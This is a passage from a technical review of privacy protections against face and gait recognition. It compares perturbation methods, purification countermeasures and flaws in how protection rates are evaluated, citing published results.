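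GaitProtector therefore preserves more of the medical information, but at least 17 in every 100 sequences went from a correct result to a wrong one. This error rate rules out screening individual patients from protected video. Researchers might tolerate the errors in a shared dataset, especially if they could train a new screening network on the protected sequences. Duan and colleagues tested only the existing network.

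Scoliosis1K has no identity labels, so privacy was measured by using each altered recording to search for its original. Among nearly 800 sequences, the original had a median rank of about 220 after GaitProtector and 251 after contour editing. Both methods therefore made most sequences hard to match to their originals, at least for a recogniser that had not been trained on protected video.

### Rounding is a weak test of adaptation

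Duan and colleagues describe the recogniser that rounds its input as an adaptive adversary. Rounding raised the share of walkers identified from 17.8% to 20.0% and lowered the impersonation rate from 52.5% to 47.5%. These small differences show that GaitProtector works mostly by changing the silhouette's shape rather than through faint greys.

But an operator can also train its recogniser on labelled walks that it has altered with GaitProtector, much as Microsoft apparently trained against Fawkes. Duan and colleagues did not test this, so the 20.0% figure applies only to recognisers that have not trained on protected walks.

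Tests of other methods suggest that recognisers identify people much better when trained on protected data. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) made simple alterations to motion-capture recordings of 57 people walking, such as adding noise or keeping only the legs. Recognisers trained on clean recordings did no better than guessing on any of the altered ones. After training on altered recordings, they could identify people in most cases, though very strong noise still gave good protection.

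Two systems from 2026, both called MIRAGE, alter skeletons. Carr, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, add a correction to every joint position, computed from the current and earlier frames. It moves the joints by 21 cm on average. They tested it on 40 people, for whom guessing would be right 2.5% of the time:

| Gait recogniser | Original skeletons | Protected skeletons | Protected skeletons, after retraining |
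|---|---|---|---|
| GaitGraph2 | 75.9% | 10.1% | 42.4% |
| GaitMixer | 54.6% | 6.5% | 25.7% |

The strongest retrained network, an action recogniser adapted to identify people, reached 49.3%. The clips show many kinds of action besides walking, so these rates may not apply to a street camera. The rates are also averages, and results varied widely between people. One recogniser without retraining could still identify the most exposed person in 44% of clips.

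*MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for smart glasses on walking. The system converts each skeleton to standard body proportions, then disturbs and smooths the joint movements. On 5,375 sequences from 50 people, a recogniser trained on the protected skeletons ranked the right person first 26% of the time and in the top five 58% of the time. A recogniser on the original skeletons ranked the right person first 90% of the time, and guessing would give about 2%. Nearly all the protection came from standardising and simplifying the skeleton, since that step alone reduced the first-place rate to 27%.

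These two systems give partial protection. Neither result gives a figure for GaitProtector, which alters silhouettes and uses a different kind of optimisation. But if retraining has a similar effect on GaitProtector, the identification rate against a prepared operator would be well above 20%.

### Whoever holds the recording

GaitProtector alters a recording before its owner releases it. Processing 30 frames, roughly a second of video, takes about three minutes on a data-centre graphics card. Duan and colleagues intend it for releasing research data, where this speed is acceptable. It cannot protect someone who walks past someone else's camera, because the camera's operator makes silhouettes from unaltered footage. It is also awkward for posting ordinary video, because its output is a sequence of silhouettes. To turn their altered silhouettes back into pictures of a clothed person, He and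 colleagues used a further network, but the success rates above come from silhouettes fed directly to the recogniser.

Other methods edit ordinary video and also need whoever is recording to cooperate. *GaitGuard* (2023) covers the lower body with its average colour during mixed-reality sessions, in which a headset films the surroundings. This reduced gait recognition accuracy by up to 68%. Umair and colleagues' smart glasses can replace each bystander with a grey rectangle. In a test with 20 people, GaitBase was then about 11% accurate, no better than guessing.

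Replacing a person's appearance while keeping their outline does much less to hide their gait. Umair and colleagues also tested DeepPrivacy2, which generates a new body and clothes in place of the original. GaitBase identified 37% of the results, compared with 38% for unaltered silhouettes. *StablePrivacy* (Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues, 2026) also generates a new appearance, but deliberately keeps the original pose in every frame so that the video remains useful for recognising actions. A gait recogniser could therefore still identify the person.

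For faces, poisoning is the usual defence against cameras that the user doesn't control. No one appears to have published a test of a gait version, in which the user would alter walking videos before posting them. Researchers have planted backdoors in gait recognisers that use wearable motion sensors, but a backdoor makes the system respond to a special signal and does not hide someone who walks past normally. Gait poisoning would also not work against a gallery made from the operator's own footage, for example from a building's entrance. If the user altered all their videos towards the same target, the videos might match each other, as masked face photographs can.

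The remaining option is to change what the camera sees. Wearing a coat takes no computation and works on anyone's camera, but SelfGait, another recogniser that He and colleagues tested, still identified 74% of people wearing one, compared with 85% of people carrying a bag and 91% of people walking normally.

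## Recognisers that clean the image first

An operator who expects perturbations can clean every picture before it reaches the feature extractor. This leaves the extractor unchanged, so it takes much less work than training a new one. The operator cleans the probe to counter evasion, and the collected photographs to counter poisoning. But cleaning also removes some real detail, and an operator who can't tell which pictures are perturbed has to accept that loss on all of them.

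### Blur, shifts, compression and noise

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. If a perturbation changes three neighbouring pixels by 8, −8 and 8 levels, the average change is less than 3 levels, so most of it disappears. If it changes all three by 8, the average is still 8. Blur therefore removes pixel-sized patterns, along with fine facial detail, but leaves broad patches such as those TI-FGSM produces.

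Shifting a picture, or cropping it and enlarging the crop, moves the perturbation away from the positions the user computed it for. The face moves too, but many recognisers can still identify it, so these steps may reduce accuracy only slightly.

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. With a rounding step of 20, strengths of 42 and 47 both become 40, so their difference is lost. The steps are usually larger for finer patterns, so faint pixel-sized noise is lost first. But strengths of 47 and 52 become 40 and 60, so a change that crosses a rounding boundary survives and can grow. In earlier tests, compression weakened Fawkes's cloaks but reduced ordinary accuracy even more, and it hardly affected LowKey's cloaks.

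Adding random noise to an image does little to counter a calculated perturbation. As the earlier linear example showed, random changes mostly cancel out instead of adding up as calculated ones do. Real recognisers aren't linear and react more strongly to noise, but the noise also affects their output on clean faces.

### Tests on social-media photographs

*Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017) measured both sides of this trade-off. The experiments used People In Photo Albums (PIPA), a collection of Flickr photographs of people in varied poses, clothes and lighting. The test set had 4,820 head crops of 366 people. The recogniser was a network trained on many other people, with a final layer fitted to these 366 from about ten pictures each. It chose one of 366 names instead of searching a gallery.

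Their perturbation budget limits the total change instead of the change at each pixel: the square root of the sum of all squared changes may not exceed 1,000. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, this allows a typical change of 2.6 levels per colour value. (The paper equates the budget with changing 2% of the pixels by one level, which doesn't fit the formula.)

DeepFool, an existing method, looks for the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong name, and stops as soon as it succeeds. Suppose the right name then has a score of 5.4 and a wrong one 5.5. Any processing that moves the difference by more than 0.1 in the right name's favour undoes the protection. Oh and colleagues therefore proposed GAMAN, which maximises

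f_w(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ),

where f_y is the score for the right name y and f_w the score for whichever wrong name w is currently the most likely. The wrong name can change along the way. GAMAN runs for 100 steps regardless of when the network first fails, so the picture ends up well inside the region of a wrong name.

The table shows how often GoogleNet, one of four networks in the study, gave the right name. "Basic iterative" is the repeated sign method without momentum. For each step except the combination in the last row, the recogniser averaged its scores over five random versions of the picture.

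| Processing before recognition | Unaltered | Basic iterative | DeepFool | GAMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Resizing and rounding only | 87.8% | 8.3% | 51.8% | 4.0% |
| Random shift, up to 10% | 87.6% | 15.8% | 75.6% | 6.6% |
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 64.0% | 16.8% | 56.5% | 15.0% |
| Blur of random width | 81.2% | 28.6% | 72.5% | 22.2% |
| Crop and resize | 85.4% | 27.4% | 76.9% | 16.7% |
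| All four, averaged with the original | 87.3% | 17.6% | 75.5% | 9.9% |

The second row covers only the steps the user must take to save the result as an ordinary image file, with no countermeasure applied. These steps alone undid more than half of DeepFool's protection. Blur was the operator's best single step against GAMAN, but it lowered recognition of unaltered pictures by 6.6 points. Noise lowered it by nearly 24 points and worked less well. The best step also depends on the network. On a 152-layer ResNet, cropping worked better than blur and raised recognition of GAMAN's pictures to 31.8%.

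### Vaccination against a known step

A user who knows that the operator blurs its pictures can include the blur when computing the perturbation, which Oh and colleagues call vaccination. This applies the averaging over transformations described earlier to a countermeasure. If the cleaning step is random, the method uses five random draws at each iteration. It requires a usable gradient for the cleaning step, or a good approximation of one.

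The next table gives GoogleNet's recognition rates for every combination. "Mixed" vaccination averages the gradients for all four steps and the unprocessed picture.

| User's perturbation | Resize and round only | Shift | Noise | Blur | Crop | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAN | 4.0% | 6.6% | 15.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% | 9.9% |
| Vaccinated against shifts | 2.5% | 2.3% | 11.6% | 18.5% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
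| Vaccinated against noise | 5.8% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 23.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% |
| Vaccinated against blur | 0.4% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Vaccinated against crops | 2.6% | 2.2% | 11.8% | 18.1% | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Mixed | 0.7% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 9.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

When the operator shifts the picture, vaccination against blur works even better than vaccination against shifts. A likely reason is that a perturbation has to consist of broad patches to survive blur, and a broad patch still covers much of the same area after a small shift. Vaccination against blur works less well against noise, so the user's best choice depends on what the operator does.

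### A game with hidden choices

The user has to choose a perturbation before posting, without knowing which cleaning step the operator will apply, and the operator doesn't know which perturbation the user chose. Oh and colleagues treat this as a constant-sum game. If the recogniser correctly identifies the person in p% of the pictures, the operator's payoff is p and the user's is 100 − p.

An invented example with two options each shows why it can help to choose at random:

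| Recognition rate | Operator doesn't blur | Operator blurs |
|---|---|---|
| User picks perturbation A | 10% | 70% |
| User picks perturbation B | 40% | 20% |

A user who always picks A can be recognised up to 70% of the time, and one who always picks B up to 40%. If the user instead picks A with probability q, expected recognition is 10q + 40(1 − q) = 40 − 30q without blur and 70q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 50q with it. As q increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the higher of the two is lowest where they are equal, at q = 1/4. Expected recognition is then 32.5% however often the operator blurs. The operator can guarantee the same rate by blurring three-eighths of the time, since 10 + 60 × 3/8 and 40 − 20 × 3/8 both equal 32.5.

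John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a balance point. If u and r are the probabilities with which the user and the operator choose among their options, there are best choices u* and r* and a value v with

p(u*, r) ≤ v ≤ p(u, r*) for every u and r.

The left half is the user's guarantee that, with u*, expected recognition cannot exceed v. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds u* from the table of rates.

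In the GoogleNet table, the best fixed choice is blur vaccination, which caps recognition at 8.6%. The best random choice uses blur vaccination for 61% of pictures and mixed vaccination for 39%, which lowers the cap to 7.3%. The operator's best reply is to add noise to 52% of pictures and blur the other 48%. The caps for the other networks are 4.9% for VGG, 8.5% for ResNet and 6.4% for AlexNet, where blur vaccination alone is optimal.

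Vaccination therefore provides most of the protection, and randomising adds only 1.3 points. Knowing the operator's habits can help more. Blur vaccination reduces recognition to 5.8% if the operator always blurs, and to 3.4% if the operator picks among the six options with equal probability.

### What the 7.3% depends on

The user computed every perturbation on the same network that the operator then used. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic and suggest black-box methods for when the network is unknown, but using them would change every rate in the table. In another experiment, they designed perturbations to fool AlexNet and ResNet while helping VGG and GoogleNet. After resizing and rounding, AlexNet and ResNet averaged 17.7% accuracy, while VGG and GoogleNet averaged 97.7%, higher than on unaltered photographs. Someone could use this to evade some recognisers while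 letting their own photo service keep sorting their pictures.

The guarantee also covers only the countermeasures in the table. If the user doesn't know that the operator can add noise, blur vaccination appears to cap recognition at 5.8%, but the true figure is 8.6%. Oh and colleagues propose extending the list as technology develops, which works for future pictures but not for those already posted.

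The payoffs count only perturbed pictures, so the operator is not penalised for damaging recognition of everyone else. The operator's supposedly optimal mixture of noise and blur would raise accuracy on perturbed pictures from about 0.5% to 7.3%, but lower it on unaltered photographs from 87.8% to about 72%. It would raise overall accuracy only if roughly 70% of all pictures were perturbed. A real operator would be more likely to blur a little or do nothing, which favours the user.

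However, a search service can search with both the original and a blurred copy, and show both sets of results. In the invented game, the user's mixture would then allow at least 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 40 = 47.5% recognition instead of 32.5%. The service would also return more strangers, but an investigator can check a short list by eye.

### Diffusion purification

The most important addition to the 2017 list is diffusion purification. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey from 2026, the standard version is DiffPure, which dates from 2022. It turns a picture x into

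x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as t, the number of noise steps, increases. A diffusion model trained on clean pictures then removes the noise step by step.

If colour values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 8 levels has a size of about 0.06. With a = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. A recogniser could still react to the perturbation under this noise. The diffusion model then denoises the picture, replacing it with one that resembles its training pictures, which don't contain the perturbation.

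Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much forces the model to invent parts of the face. In *Iterative Window Mean Filter*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that noise-based purification is impractical for recovering a person's true identity because it changes or hides facial features. They work on face authentication, where purification only has to stop an impostor's picture from passing for somebody else. An operator trying to identify the user also needs the cleaned picture to match the user again.

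Wang and colleagues' own cleaner, IWMF-Diff, starts with a blurring filter instead of random noise. The filter picks many random positions and replaces all nine pixels of a 3 × 3 window at each one with their average, so a window with the values 1 to 9 becomes nine fives. Windows overlap, so later ones average values that earlier ones have already changed. A diffusion model then restores the blurred face. According to Wang and colleagues, this recovers some of the accuracy on genuine faces that the filter alone loses.

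If purification took one second per picture, a single processor would need about 2,200 years to clean a gallery of 70 billion, but only one second to clean a probe. At Clearview's scale, diffusion purification is therefore a more immediate threat to evasion than to poisoning, although an operator could still clean the pictures of a few people it cares about.

### Cleaners that have seen the protection

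DiffPure needs no examples of the protection it removes. An operator with a copy of the user's tool can do better by applying it to clean photographs and training a network to reverse the change. *FaceGuard*, an early face cleaner from 2020, trained a network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it, keeping the correction small so that the face didn't change much.

*PuFace* (Wen, 2024) applied the idea to Fawkes and LowKey. The cleaner learns from pairs of cloaked and natural photographs, with the cloaks made stronger than normal. It is trained to match both the pixels of the natural photograph and its features in a separate extractor. The operator runs every collected photograph through the cleaner before training the recogniser, so there is no need to detect the cloaked ones.

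Across six recognisers, PuFace reduced the cloaks' average success rate from 69.8% to 7.6%, while accuracy for ordinary users stayed above 99%. For a nearest-photograph recogniser based on VGGFace2, Fawkes's success fell from 97.4% to 3.3% and LowKey's from 77.8% to 0.9%. In the same comparison, generic cleaners, including a denoiser combined with super-resolution, failed to remove the cloaks. PuFace used knowledge of the protection, but the cloaks were computed without knowledge of PuFace, as is realistic for photographs already online.

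Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, used LFW, a collection of everyday photographs of public figures, to compare cleaners that had different amounts of information. One cleaner, CycleGAN, learns to translate between two collections of pictures without matching pairs. Another, BINN, trains on pairs of protected and clean photographs. The table shows protection rates after cleaning.

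| Protection | DiffPure: no examples | CycleGAN: unpaired pictures | BINN: matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 23.1% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| Chameleon | 70.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| ARFP, the team's own method | 93.4% | 86.5% | 91.2% |

The two older methods lose more protection as the cleaner gets more information. The eight recognisers listed for the study misidentify about 9% of unaltered faces on average. If the cleaning test used the same recognisers, Fawkes's misidentification rate of 10.1% means hardly any protection was left. Chameleon's rate of 70% after DiffPure fits Wang and colleagues' objection that purification often fails to restore the true identity, but its 22% after BINN shows that the picture still held enough information for a better-informed cleaner to recover that identity.

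Tests against image generators point the same way. There, users perturb their photographs so that a generator trained on them can't produce new pictures of them. This is a different aim from avoiding recognition, but the perturbations are similar:

- *Fragile by Design*, a study from 2025, tested a protection called SimAC. At first, software found no face in 97% of the generated pictures. After DiffPure, it found one in every picture, and the faces resembled the user more.
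- In *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics*, published in July 2026, protection lowered the similarity between generated faces and the user from 0.50 to 0.22. DiffPure brought it back up to 0.38, about half of the way.
- *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, from November 2026, found that two cleaners based on large image generators removed most of the protection of every method it tested, including its own. That method had been trained to resist purification, which did help against lighter processing.

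### When the user knows the cleaner

A user who has a copy of the cleaner can gain the advantage. Vaccination also works against diffusion purification, but the program has to trace gradients back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes attacks that process the chain in segments to use less memory. In Wang and colleagues' tests, impersonation attacks computed with full knowledge of the defence and full access to the recogniser succeeded 99.4% of the time against DiffPure and 77.4% against IWMF-Diff. A user without access to either the defence or the recogniser can expect a much lower success rate.

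ARFP, the third method in the cleaning table, is designed to resist cleaners that weren't used in its training. A protecting network generates the perturbation from the photograph and a secret 256-bit key. During training, a stand-in cleaner repeatedly learns to restore the original photographs, and the protecting network then learns to make that restoration fail. The owner can restore a picture with the key, but a single wrong bit in the key spoils the result.

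BINN is a cleaner trained on examples of the protection, and ARFP is trained against a stand-in cleaner. ARFP's protection rate under BINN is 91.2%, but it falls to 24.5% without that training and to 41.2% without the key. Both of these weaker versions still protect about 94% of pictures when nobody cleans them, so a test without cleaning would have missed the difference.

This is good evidence for training against a cleaner, but it covers only the cleaners that Zhang and colleagues tried, and they don't claim a general guarantee. Their threat model also assumes the operator can't access the protecting network's parameters. If ARFP became a public program, an operator could run it with thousands of random keys and train a new cleaner on the results. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, by a different Zhang team, finds that protection claims fail most often against an operator who knows the method,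 and that most methods have been tested only against fixed or weakly adaptive opponents.

### Purification inside the user's own generator

*Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) weakens the purification that happens when the user's own tool generates the protected picture, although its title suggests a defence against cleaners such as DiffPure. In a method such as DiffProtect, the diffusion model removes part of the perturbation along with the noise, which undermines the protection.

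Their method works on a single portrait in three stages:

1. It runs the portrait backwards through part of the image generator Stable Diffusion, stopping at step 3 of 20.
2. For each of these steps, it learns an "unconditional embedding", a list of numbers that guides the model when there is no text prompt. Training makes each denoising step reproduce the corresponding code from stage 1, so the model keeps more fine detail, including any perturbation added later.
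3. It fixes these embeddings and adjusts the noisy code over 35 rounds, so that the generated face matches a target person on three surrogate recognisers. A second term keeps the model's internal attention maps close to those of the original portrait, which preserves the structure of the face.

On two portrait collections and the four standard recognisers, the altered pictures matched their targets 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 77.9% for DiffAM and 51.1% for DiffProtect. Altering one portrait took about 15 seconds on a high-end graphics card. Adjusting the codes at all three steps instead of learning the embeddings raised success on MobileFace slightly, from 91.6% to 93.4%, but the pictures looked less natural and took 23 seconds each.

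Salar and colleagues smoothed the protected pictures to test the protection against "adaptive adversaries". The strongest filter, which averages 5 × 5 pixels, lowered the average success rate on one collection from 76.8% to 74.4%. Neither the protection nor the filter was tailored to the other, so this tests routine processing rather than an adaptive adversary. The result does show that the changes are broad enough to survive blur.

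The paper doesn't test what happens when an operator purifies the finished picture with its own diffusion model. The learned embeddings wouldn't help directly, because they stay on the user's computer. The operator receives only the picture and would purify it with an ordinary model, the same kind of process that removed DiffProtect's changes. Some of the perturbation might survive, since it has already passed through one denoiser, but the 79.2% figure doesn't measure that.

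### Face restoration

Restoration networks turn blurred, noisy or compressed faces into sharp ones. An operator can use one in the hope that it will remove a perturbation as it would other damage, but it may also change the user's features into those of a more typical face.

*AEGIS*, a 2025 method that perturbs 3D face avatars, held up well in such a test. Its basic version computes the perturbations without taking the cleaners into account. After cleaning with GFPGAN, a face restorer, or Real-ESRGAN, which increases resolution, the recogniser still matched none of the avatars to their owners. The best ordinary denoiser restored only 3.3% of the matches. However, the perturbation budget was 0.2, about three times the 16/255 common for photographs, though avatars and photographs are hard to compare directly. Neither restoration network is a diffusion purifier or was trained on AEGIS's perturbations,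 so the result doesn't contradict the findings for Fawkes and Chameleon.

Restoration is a bigger problem for people who pixelate their faces. In *Transferable Facial Privacy Protection against Blind Face Restoration via Domain-Consistent Adversarial Obfuscation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that retraining restorers on pixelated examples was enough for them to recover pixelated faces with high probability. They therefore compute the obfuscation using surrogate restorers and try to avoid relying on the peculiarities of any one of them, so that it also works on restorers the user has never seen. They report that the protection holds even if the operator retrains a restorer on pictures obfuscated this way.

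## What measured protection rates mean in deployed systems

Papers on face protection often report that over 90% of altered photographs no longer match the user. This rate depends on how the experimenters prepared the photographs, where they set the match threshold, which photographs they compared and whose faces they used. Changing one of these choices can halve the rate even if the altered photographs stay the same.

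### One method in thirteen aligned the face

Deployed recognisers normally align each face before comparing it. To check whether experiments do the same, Parlayıcı and colleagues read the released code of thirteen protection methods from 2021 to 2026. For three methods without an evaluation script, they relied on other code or the paper. Only TIP-IM's test detected and aligned faces. Four tests, including those for CLIP2Protect and Protego, cropped the picture to the detector's box but didn't align the face. Seven, including those for DiffAM and DiffProtect, shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size. The Adv-CPG paper doesn't document this step.

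To measure the effect, the team altered 1,000 portraits from FFHQ, a public collection, and tested the same files as whole photographs and as aligned faces. With MI-FGSM, the standard momentum method, and a budget of 16 levels, 54.8% of the altered pictures failed to match their clean originals as whole photographs and 24.4% failed as aligned faces. For SSM-Attack, the team's own method for concentrating the perturbation on the face, the rate fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. These rates are averages over the four standard recognisers, with each held out in turn and a separate threshold for each kind of input.

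### Sampling grids and scale

The obvious explanation is that alignment crops away part of the perturbation along with the background. To test this, Parlayıcı and colleagues added the elements of alignment one at a time on 300 portraits. The table gives the change in protection rate in percentage points.

| Element added | MI-FGSM | SSM-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the perturbation outside the face crop | −4.7 | −0.4 |
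| Resample the face at its aligned size and position | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotate it upright | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Find the eyes, nose and mouth on the altered picture | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Cropping reduces protection only a little. The last element increases it, because the perturbation moves the detector's estimates of the facial points by about 2.6 pixels and the recogniser receives a slightly misaligned face. Adding the elements in a different order might change the individual figures, but resampling clearly has the largest effect.

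Resampling computes a new grid of pixels from the old one. Suppose a perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 levels along a row, and the software shrinks the row by keeping every second pixel. If it keeps the odd-numbered pixels, every remaining value is +8. If it keeps the even-numbered pixels, every value is −8, the reverse of what the user calculated. A broader pattern, with four values of +8 followed by four of −8, shrinks to +8, +8, −8, −8 in both cases.

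MI-FGSM produces mostly fine noise, so its protection depends on how the grid is aligned. When Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the grid by half a pixel of the shrunken picture, without changing its scale, MI-FGSM's protection rate on IR152 fell from 66% to 10.5%. SSM-Attack, which produces broader patterns, lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any of the four recognisers.

SSM-Attack is sensitive to scale instead. The photographs in this test are 256 pixels wide, and most of the recognisers accept images 112 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole photograph fits all 256 pixels into that width, but the aligned crop fits in only about 199 of them, so the face reaches the recogniser 1.28 times larger than in the attack's calculation. SSM-Attack protected 95.3% of photographs from IR152 when the scale matched, 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times larger and 52.3% when it was 1.47 times larger.

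A shared grid can also make a perturbation seem to transfer better than it does. Three of the four standard recognisers use input images 112 pixels wide, so when one of them is the unseen recogniser, it samples whole photographs exactly as two of the surrogates do. FaceNet uses images 160 pixels wide, and in one test against it, MI-FGSM lost only 9.5 points to alignment. When Parlayıcı and colleagues put FaceNet on the same grid as the surrogates, the loss rose to 28.5 points. Some of the apparent transfer between networks therefore came from resizing the picture in the same way.

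Broader noise loses much less protection to alignment. In another test, the team computed MI-FGSM's perturbation at 128 × 128 pixels and enlarged it to fit the photograph. Its protection rate on whole photographs rose slightly, from 59.3% to 62.9%, and the loss from alignment fell from 18.6 to 7.9 percentage points.

### Thresholds copied since 2021

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each standard recogniser. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced these thresholds to July 2021 code for Adv-Makeup, a method that applies a perturbation as eye shadow. Its developers tested it on faces they had already aligned. Seven later programs contain the same thresholds to six decimal places, although most of them score whole photographs or box crops. No paper in the chain explains where the numbers came from.

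The thresholds are supposed to give a false accept rate of 1%. The actual rate is fairly close to that on aligned faces, but on whole photographs too many pairs of strangers pass as the same person. Backgrounds and framing make pictures of different people more alike, so whole photographs need a higher threshold.

| Recogniser | Copied threshold | Threshold that gives 1% on whole photographs | Actual false accept rate, whole photographs | Actual false accept rate, aligned faces |
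|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 5.4% | 0.8% |

A threshold that is too low makes dodging look less successful and impersonation more successful. Suppose an altered whole photograph has a similarity of 0.35 on MobileFace. At the copied threshold of 0.302 this is a match, which means a failed dodge if the comparison is with the user, or a successful impersonation if it is with the target. At the correct threshold of 0.402 it is not a match, and both results are reversed. Published tests on whole photographs therefore understate dodging and overstate impersonation, which is usually the headline figure.

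Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the released code of two impersonation methods and scored the results with both the wrong and the correct thresholds. With the correct ones, AMT-GAN's success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%, and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. Aligning the faces then made no clear difference to AMT-GAN's rate, but DiffAM's was 8.1 percentage points higher on aligned faces. For these two methods, the inflated rates are explained by the wrong thresholds rather than by whether the faces were aligned.

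Part of the gap between DiffAM's rate here and the 75.8% in its own paper remains unexplained. The paper averages over five reference pictures of makeup, while the released program uses one by default. Using all five closed only 15% of the gap. Changing only the makeup moved one recogniser's result from 49% to 81%, so a published average is a poor guide to what a particular user would get. Published scores can also differ for no stated reason. The Adv-CPG and DiffAM papers both report AMT-GAN's success on IRSE50 with the same portrait collection and nominal thresholds, but one gives 53.3% and the other 77.0%.

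The copied thresholds may also help explain why unaltered portraits often matched their assigned targets in the Flux-Guard tests, especially on MobileFace, whose copied threshold allows the most false matches.

### A comparison without thresholds

Even with correct thresholds, protection rates are a poor measure of alignment's effect. A method that protects 3% of whole photographs can lose at most three percentage points. A method that protects nearly everybody may also lose few, because most of its pictures score far enough below the threshold to stay below it after alignment.

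Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore compare similarities directly. For each kind of input, let the margin be

m = τ − cos(altered, clean),

where τ is the threshold. A positive margin means that the photograph is protected. Going from whole photographs to aligned faces changes the margin by

(τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (cos_aligned − cos_whole).

An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself in both cases, so its margin changes by τ_aligned − τ_whole. That part has nothing to do with the perturbation. Subtracting it leaves the paired cosine shift,

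Δcos = cos_whole − cos_aligned,

which contains no threshold. If an altered picture has a similarity of 0.20 as a whole photograph and 0.34 after alignment, the shift is −0.14. A negative value means that the test on whole photographs overstated the protection.

The table shows both measures for MI-FGSM on 300 portraits.

| Budget, in levels | Protection rate on whole photographs | Points lost after alignment | Paired cosine shift |
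|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 | −0.030 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 | −0.037 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 | −0.028 |

The loss in points varies about eightfold, while the shift hardly changes. Testing only the strongest perturbation could therefore make alignment seem unimportant, because most photographs would have similarity scores too far from the match threshold for the shift to change the result. The shift is useful for comparing tests, but it isn't enough to predict how often a recogniser will find a user, which also depends on the threshold and on who is in the gallery.

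### TIP-IM did better after alignment

Before running the test, Parlayıcı and colleagues recorded a prediction that TIP-IM would protect aligned faces better than whole photographs. TIP-IM computes its perturbation on the aligned crop, so it should do better there if a perturbation works best on the grid it was computed for. It protected 17.8% of whole photographs and 42.9% of aligned faces. Protection improved on all four recognisers, with the largest gain on MobileFace, from 5.7% to 46.3%.

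Testing on whole photographs can therefore rank methods wrongly as well as inflate their rates. TIP-IM came last of four methods by 42 points in that test, but on aligned faces it scored within the range of the other three. The team ran TIP-IM with different targets and surrogates from the original paper, so the two papers' absolute rates are not comparable, but TIP-IM's improvement on aligned faces does not depend on that comparison.

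### Newer recognisers

Parlayıcı and colleagues also scored the altered photographs on three newer networks. A 50-layer ResNet and a compact MobileFaceNet were trained on the WebFace600K dataset, and a 100-layer ResNet was trained on the Glint360K dataset. Each cell of the table gives the protection rate on whole photographs, then on aligned faces. The last two rows show the team's remedy, which includes alignment when calculating the perturbation.

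| Perturbation | Four standard recognisers | 50-layer ResNet | MobileFaceNet | 100-layer ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% → 24.4% | 31.1% → 0.6% | 58.9% → 5.9% | 32.6% → 0.7% |
| SSM-Attack | 92.9% → 86.0% | 69.0% → 25.8% | 91.3% → 73.1% | 66.2% → 20.5% |
| MI-FGSM, through alignment | 68.2% → 74.6% | 48.8% → 38.6% | 66.9% → 62.2% | 54.8% → 42.0% |
| SSM-Attack, through alignment | 95.9% → 98.2% | 91.0% → 81.6% | 96.1% → 97.5% | 91.9% → 78.4% |

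SSM-Attack's protection rate falls from 93% on the usual test to about 20% on an aligned 100-layer network. Neither the newer network nor alignment alone would have caused such a large drop. Plain MI-FGSM gives almost no protection against the two ResNets.

The remedy recovers much of the loss. On the standard recognisers, it raises MI-FGSM's protection rate on aligned faces from 24.4% to 74.6%. For SSM-Attack, random rescaling without using the face's position produced about half of the improvement, and alignment produced the rest. The remedy works less evenly on newer networks, where MI-FGSM still fails for 38% to 61% of photographs. It does not noticeably worsen the pictures, since the structural similarity between MI-FGSM's images and the originals falls only from 0.641 to 0.633.

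How tightly the portraits are framed also affects the result. In the LADN collection, the face already fills almost as much of the photograph as it does in an aligned crop. SSM-Attack without the remedy protected 86% of these aligned portraits from the 100-layer network, compared with 20.5% on FFHQ. Neither figure may apply to holiday pictures that show a small face in a wide landscape.

### Face++ and Amazon Rekognition

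Parlayıcı and colleagues submitted about 100 of the altered photographs to each of two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition, to test whether the service would match each one to its clean original. For comparison, the laboratory columns below give results on IR152. Amazon scores similarity from 0 to 100, and its documentation gives 80 as the threshold for a match.

| Perturbation | Laboratory, whole photographs | Laboratory, aligned faces | Face++ | Amazon, threshold 80 | Amazon, threshold 50 |
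|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72% | 13% | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| SSM-Attack | 100% | 72% | 62% | 18% | 10% |
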